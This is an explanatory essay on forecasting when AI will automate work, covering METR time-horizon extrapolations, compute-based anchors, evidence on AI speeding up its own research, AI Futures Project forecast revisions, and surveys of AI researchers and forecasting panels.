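Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A working year of about 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. METR (2026) estimates 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used four to four and a half months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

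The dates also depend on the success rate required. An employer would hardly be satisfied with a system that failed at half of its year-long projects, but requiring 80% success makes the horizon much shorter. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% success and about 20 minutes at 80%, a gap of 1.5 doublings. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. The table shows when the trend would reach a working year if the gap stayed at either of these sizes.

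| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success, with Sonnet 3.7's gap | 80% success, with Opus 4.5's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2030 | November 2030 | November 2031 |

The dates span four years, even though every row starts from the same measurement. An error in that measurement would change the dates less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, each date would be only one doubling time later, or between three and six and a half months.

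It is unclear which gap to expect in future. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon. That ratio is close to Sonnet 3.7's but far from Opus 4.5's.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster could therefore date the arrival of year-long horizons to 2026 or to the 2030s, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

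*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also extends METR's trend to a 2,000-hour year, and gives a range of dates by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamplings of the models. That range reflects only how much the answer depends on which models are in the data. It understates the full uncertainty because it doesn't cover uncertainty about METR's tasks.

METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Its newer task set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data can't show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude Mythos, the last model on METR's chart, had reached this limit by May 2026.

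Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Having four engineers each spend a year on a single task, at $100 an hour, would cost $800,000. So almost all of the line from 12 hours to 2,000 covers task lengths that nobody has tested.

### Forecasts based on computing power

An older method is to estimate how much computation it would take to train the system, and when somebody will be able to afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so she used several biological processes as reference points, or *biological anchors*.

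The lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. The highest was all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra weighted these and several intermediate anchors by how plausible she found them, added forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median forecast of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

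The two extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, but exponential growth in computation makes the range of forecast dates much narrower. If the computation available for training grows fivefold each year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years, so each tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by 1.4 years. The full factor of 10^17 shifts it by 24 years.

An error in the growth rate, by contrast, compounds every year. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these make *effective compute* grow about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a system that needed a million times today's effective compute would be six years away.

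If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, the same system would take about nine years. It would take less than four years if algorithms improved tenfold each year instead of threefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the initial stage of training and others cover everything.

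Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". The method also assumes that enough computation, used roughly as it is today, will produce the system. If the system also needs something else, such as a way to retain what it learns from experience, it could arrive much later than any of these growth rates imply.

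### Does faster AI research compound?

All of these extrapolations treat the growth rate as given, but AI systems now help write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI. If that speeds up research, the next generation arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Forecasters who expect this process to compound give much earlier dates than those who expect it to fade, even if they agree about what AI can do today.

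Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, worked out what compounding would require. Their central quantity is an *elasticity*, *E*: if algorithms become 1% more efficient, the amount by which researchers improve them each year changes by *E*%, with the number of human researchers and the computing power held fixed. Two effects contribute to it:

*E* = (effect of past progress on further progress) + (effect of better AI on further progress)

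The first effect is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The second is the amount that better algorithms improve AI's abilities, multiplied by the amount that those abilities speed up the search for better algorithms.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency takes a year to double. If *E* is 1, every later doubling also takes a year. If *E* is 0.5, the next doubling takes 1.4 years and the one after that two years, so progress keeps slowing. If *E* is 1.5, the next doubling takes about eight and a half months and the one after that six months. If *E* stayed at 1.5, the doublings would become infinitely fast within three and a half years, which is impossible, so something would have to bring *E* down first. Cunningham and colleagues call any period with *E* above 1 a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

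To estimate whether AI has reached that point, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers said that a model made them about four times as productive. Even if research as a whole had become four times as productive, the gain would be only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

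The engineers' figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion for that period. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note on the work, two of the researchers at METR (2026) wrote that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

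In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

Two months later METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI was speeding up its own development. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding: since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on Anthropic's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the yearly gain as about 15 points before the change and 29 after. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of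 the acceleration by October 2026.

Naam could not have seen most of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, the pace has not changed. The faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Most of the reasons for caution about the number come from METR itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats their estimates as very weak evidence because they gave them with little thought in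 informal Slack polls.

Faster progress also doesn't prove that *E* is above 1. Anthropic's staff and computing power changed, and AI might produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. As with Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only some parts of the work, progress soon depends on the parts it can't improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent with this limit to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit.

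METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. I think the report's numbers plainly show that a speed-up due to AI is more likely than not, but the report leaves open whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing.

### How AI Futures changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project builds the feedback into its forecasts. In its model, raising effective compute makes AI better at coding and at *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both improvements speed up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute further. The group has published its reasoning several times since 2025, so outsiders can see why its forecast dates changed.

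| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario "AI 2027" has AI fully automating coding, then AI research, in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
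| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. "AI 2027" was explicitly a story about one possible future, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* notes, while the later updates give probabilities. The milestone also changes between rows. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

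The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The April update moved the dates earlier again, partly because horizons were doubling faster and partly because the group lowered the 80% horizon it assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone moves the dates more than six months earlier, and no measurement settles which requirement is right.

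By August the group had become somewhat less confident in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

METR's report on Anthropic arrived less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what it implied. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The authors then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

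| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research productivity per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

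Most of the results fall in 2027, but they are less independent than they look. Several use data from the same company over the same few months, and the two that rely most on employees' estimates would both be skewed if the employees exaggerated. The earliest date is the least reliable because it comes from the few runs of the model that happened to match the new evidence, and these runs have unusual settings. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, choosing its most extreme runs won't fix the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

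The public cannot check the central evidence either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and according to Infobae, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but the forecast then depends on trusting METR's judgement. Lifland and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on METR being right.

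A member of the AI Futures Project said that the uncertainty in such forecasts should fall on average with each year of data, but "could easily go up". This could happen if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability would then spread over many later years, when computing power and the number of researchers will be growing more slowly.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a large condition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump did not, according to The Indian Express.

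To make an overall forecast, a forecaster must also estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose she puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60% if nobody slows down and 10% otherwise. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 45%. If she thinks it has a 70% chance, her overall forecast falls to 25%, although her view of the technology is the same. Trends in computing power and benchmarks are of little help in estimating the chance of a slowdown, which depends on politics and on whether rival companies trust one another.

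The forecast can also affect the outcome. Lifland and colleagues published theirs quickly because they regard a superhuman AI researcher as extremely dangerous and want governments and companies to pause or slow development. If readers are persuaded and act, the predicted event will not happen in 2027, and nobody will be able to tell from that whether the forecast was wrong. A short or partial pause would make the forecast even harder to judge, because people could disagree about whether the pause was substantial.

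Opposition can slow AI development without any agreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. If AI progress still depends on more computing power, enough cancellations would slow it as a treaty would, but less predictably.

### From an automated researcher to AGI

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI by most definitions, because it could still be poor at drafting a contract or comforting a patient. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback to continue. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and remain slow elsewhere.

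Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is the likely outcome, because he thinks a system learns to solve problems only by meeting them, and most of the world's problems arise outside data centres. An automated laboratory could improve its models on every test it has and still have to wait for slow, expensive experience in hospitals, courts and factories before they performed well there. The counter-argument is that an automated researcher might discover a much more efficient way to learn, so that a system would need only a few weeks in a hospital to become a competent administrator. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible too.

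The AI Futures forecasts partly allow for the gap by including a separate forecast for AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues think this has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is less certain than their forecast for the researcher but still very early. This is a higher standard than many definitions of AGI set. Competent AGI, for example, requires only median skill at most mental tasks, so it could arrive much sooner. High-level machine intelligence could arrive much later, because it also covers physical work.

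## What surveys of AI researchers report

Most published dates for high-level machine intelligence come from surveys of AI researchers, which go back to at least 2009. In the best known early survey, in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 170 respondents' median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

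The dates differed between groups of respondents. The 72 respondents from the AGI conferences, who had presumably already decided that AGI was worth working on, had a median of 2040 for the 50% chance. The 29 respondents from the most-cited authors had a median of 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a broader group of researchers. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whatever their paper was about. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, which had 2,778.

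### Every task or every occupation

The survey asks about full automation in two ways. One question defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Surgery would therefore count as a task machines can accomplish once a machine could operate better and more cheaply than any surgeon, even if every hospital refused to buy it.

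HLMI is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. A machine could meet theirs while being no better than a typical worker and failing at a large minority of professions. It would fall short of HLMI if people remained better or cheaper at even one task, such as wiring an old house.

The other question is about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is automatable. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same.

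The two questions also differ in what comes before them. For HLMI, respondents are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers leave out the chance that, for instance, a war halts research. The FAOL question has no such instruction. Respondents reach it after answering questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after thinking of an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated.

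### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts randomly divides its respondents into two groups. The *fixed-probabilities* group gives the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The *fixed-years* group gives the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the answers from 2023. In the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure, and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

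| Question about HLMI | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Some researchers thought HLMI was very unlikely to arrive in the next 20 years, while others gave it a 75% chance.

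The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents were randomly assigned to name either a year or a probability, so the two groups should have held similar views. Those asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for a probability gave a median of 50% at 40 years.

After pooling each group's answers, Grace and colleagues found a similar difference, with the fixed-years form giving 34 years and the other form 17. If the survey had used only one form, its headline date would have been either 2057 or 2040. They combined the groups and reported 2047. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

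Both forms of the question can influence the answers. Asking for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely implies that there is such a year, so respondents may be less likely to consider that HLMI could take centuries. Asking for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years lets a sceptic answer 0% to all three, but it may also suggest that 40 years is a long time to wait.

### From three answers to one curve

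Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts fits a curve to them to get a complete forecast distribution. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves for waiting times, in which one number sets the curve's shape and another sets how far it stretches into the future. A computer looks for the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's.

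A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, but usually not through three, so the fit sometimes misrepresents what a respondent said. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. When Adamczewski tried curves that passed through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed, so the poor fits seem to have little effect on it.

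AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking, for each year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by then. The survey's median forecast is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years would not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a single respondent cannot distort an average of probabilities as much.

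### Three invented respondents

Suppose that only three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, answered the survey, and that their fitted curves gave these probabilities:

| HLMI by the end of | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 2040 | 90% | 5% | 1% | 32% |
| 2070 | 100% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2090 | 100% | 50% | 39% | 63% |
| 2100 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
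| 2150 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The pooled median is 2070, but the three people's own medians are 2030, 2090 and 2100, all at least 20 years away from it. Ana is certain that HLMI will have arrived by 2070, and the other two think it probably won't have. If all three had given exactly a 50% chance by 2070, the published figure would still have been 2070.

Averaging also gives Ana great influence over the early dates. The average reaches 10% once she alone gives about 30%, which she does before 2030. Neither Ben nor Chloe gives a 10% chance until after 2040. A pooled 10% year can therefore reflect the views of a confident minority, even when most respondents consider that year far too early.

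Another method is to take the middle probability for each year instead of the mean. The pooled forecast would then be Ben's, with a median of 2090, and it would stay the same however early Ana's dates were. This method produces a narrower forecast because it ignores how extreme the other answers are. Adamczewski used it but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

The real answers about FAOL resemble the invented ones. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average around that time was about 50%, but hardly any respondents gave a probability close to that. Some also doubted that FAOL would arrive by much later dates, and the pooled probability did not reach 80% until 2843. Answers about HLMI were less polarised.

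Readers can easily miss this disagreement because the published graphs show a narrow band around the average. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. It narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much. A band covering 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the whole graph. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of respondents. With HLMI and FAOL combined, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

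### The dates since 2016

The dates for the latest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The other dates come from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey taken | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
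| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a wait of 37 years, which gives 2059 when added to 2022. But a wait of 37 years and five months from the beginning of August 2022 would end in January 2060.

In the 2022 survey, respondents' pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that outperform people at everything, by 2029. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, about four years away, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

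In eight years, researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18, which moved their median forecast date 19 years earlier. If they had learned nothing new in that time, the median should have drifted later as years passed without HLMI.

The median forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but the new respondents' opinions resembled the others', so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

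Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median dates for 32 of these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the first survey were later.

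These results are hard to reconcile, because HLMI requires a machine to do all of those tasks. Respondents may have expected machines to master the remaining, harder tasks much faster than the earlier ones. Or they may have answered the HLMI question from a general sense of AI progress, without working through what HLMI would involve.

### Why FAOL comes 56 years after HLMI

In every round, researchers have put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI. Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation.

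The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect machines to be better than people at everything and then sit idle for generations while the world stays normal. The survey also asked about an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, which makes the expectation of a normal world even stranger. At ten times the present pace, 56 years would bring more than five centuries of ordinary progress.

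Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to differences between the two sets of questions. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't be the main cause. By Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the pooled chance of FAOL by 2051 was 20%, while the pooled chance of HLMI by then was above 50%. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have had to see at least a 60% chance that some disaster would hold back science before 2051, and few can have believed that.

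The questions about particular occupations are a more promising explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the last job that machines will take over, perhaps priest or psychotherapist, has a hard case in mind when asked about *all* occupations. Respondents to the HLMI question may think of ordinary tasks, although "every task" includes the hard ones. If this is right, the FAOL respondents thought more carefully about what full automation requires, and their later date deserves more attention than it gets.

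But the word "occupation" may also mislead people. It brings to mind licences, trade unions and customers who prefer a human, and respondents may have allowed for these despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. In that case the FAOL dates are too late. The published results don't show which explanation is better. A future survey could give the same people both definitions and ask them to explain any difference between their answers.

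Whatever the cause, the gap between answers about occupations and answers about tasks shows that many researchers do not have a settled belief about when full automation will be possible. They form an estimate when asked, and it depends heavily on how the question leads them to picture the future. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". The HLMI median moved by five years between the last two surveys, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the two questions.

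The trend is more reliable than any of the dates. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical since 2016, so whatever distorts the answers probably does so in each round. Both medians have become much earlier since 2022, which is good evidence that researchers' expectations have really changed.

Adamczewski would treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pool the answers. For 2023, this gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The practical argument for pooling is that most readers will remember only one number and, given two, will choose the one that suits them. Among 20 works that cited the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date.

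A single figure would make that kind of selection harder, but 2073 has the same weakness as the pooled median for Ana, Ben and Chloe. It lies between two contradictory sets of answers, and nobody knows whether respondents would settle near it if they noticed the contradiction. Adamczewski's advice to publish at least two points of the forecast, such as the 20% and 80% years, seems sound whichever questions the forecast is based on.

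Definitions also get mixed up when survey results are reported elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, correctly warns that the wording of these questions has a large effect on the answers. But it describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. A reader would conclude that researchers in 2023 expected this fairly modest machine by 2047, but they were asked about one that outperforms people at everything. If AI Impacts had asked about the modest machine, the date would probably have been earlier.

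The 2023 survey also asked respondents, without using a definition of this kind, how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 years for FAOL. The calculation assumes steady progress, but most respondents said that progress in their area had sped up.

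### Who answers, and who doesn't

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who reply hold the same views as those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could check for people who never replied, but those do not include opinions about AGI.

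Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI before 2042 and half expect it later. If researchers who expect it early were twice as likely to fill in the survey, perhaps because the subject excites or frightens them, they would make up only a third of the people invited. The typical AI researcher would then expect HLMI considerably later than 2042.

The pooled date also depends on where respondents come from. In the first three surveys, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A conference that attracts more authors from Asia could therefore make the pooled date earlier even if no individual's forecast changed.

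The choice of whom to invite can bias a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions the concern that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, which would make the forecast dates too early. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. Their absence may make the dates too late, since they work with models that the public has not seen. METR saw the recent acceleration at Anthropic clearly only when it included unreleased models.

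Staff at these companies know more about the newest models, but they also have money and reputations at stake, so their view isn't necessarily correct. Portfolio reports that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of forecasters, expects far less progress than the companies' leaders do.

Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill in forecasting. Someone who designs better training methods knows a great deal about what current systems cannot do, but the date of HLMI also depends on investment, energy and politics, which that person may understand no better than the general public does.

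### Answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. It published the previous survey much faster, finishing it in late October 2023 and releasing the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) in early January. In July 2025, somebody asked for newer figures in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), an online discussion. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they appeared 14 months later.

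The age of these answers matters because the field is changing quickly. The respondents had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, and they answered ten months before the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic. News stories from the autumn of 2026 that give 2042 as the date researchers "now" expect are describing opinions from before these developments.

Correcting for the delay by extending the trend assumes that the median will keep moving at the same rate. The HLMI median moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, so another 22 months at that rate, to October 2026, would bring it to about 2034. Extending the trend from 2016 to 2022 in the same way would have predicted a median of about 2060 in 2023, but it fell to 2047. According to Grace and colleagues, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who can update their answers at any time, had a median in 2025 of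 2031 for AGI, which is a different milestone from HLMI.

### A small survey from October 2026

A more recent survey was much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. The Romanian site Playtech gives the results in detail in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

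| When will AGI arrive? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 |

The other 31 people gave a later date or no date, so two thirds of the sample thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years.

This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys because Cybernews's definition of AGI left out physical work, required "a wide range" of tasks instead of every task, and set no condition on cost. Someone could consistently believe that AGI in this sense exists and that HLMI is decades away. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the 22.3% as a sign that researchers still disagree about both the definition of AGI and how advanced the technology is.

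The survey is too small to measure opinion precisely. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random from all AI researchers, the true share who believe AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. The survey may also have attracted people with strong views, because many of the questions were about risk and the heads of AI companies were publicly debating a slowdown at the time. More than half of the respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

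Some of the answers also seem to conflict. In the Cybernews survey, 54 of the 103 respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 must therefore have given both answers. Most of them may expect the breakthrough soon, which is a coherent though bold forecast.

Twenty-three respondents said that AGI already exists, but only 20 in the whole survey said that current methods are enough to achieve it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough. They may be among the 27 who said that these methods might be enough, though that would be an oddly cautious answer from someone who thinks AGI already exists.

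## Forecasting panels and how accurate forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to find out which respondents forecast well, which a one-off survey cannot show. The institute questions the same people every month, and many of the questions are about events that will happen or not soon enough for the forecasts to be checked.

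### Who is on the LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), 119 of them work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 *superforecasters*. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate for several years, but on geopolitical questions, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

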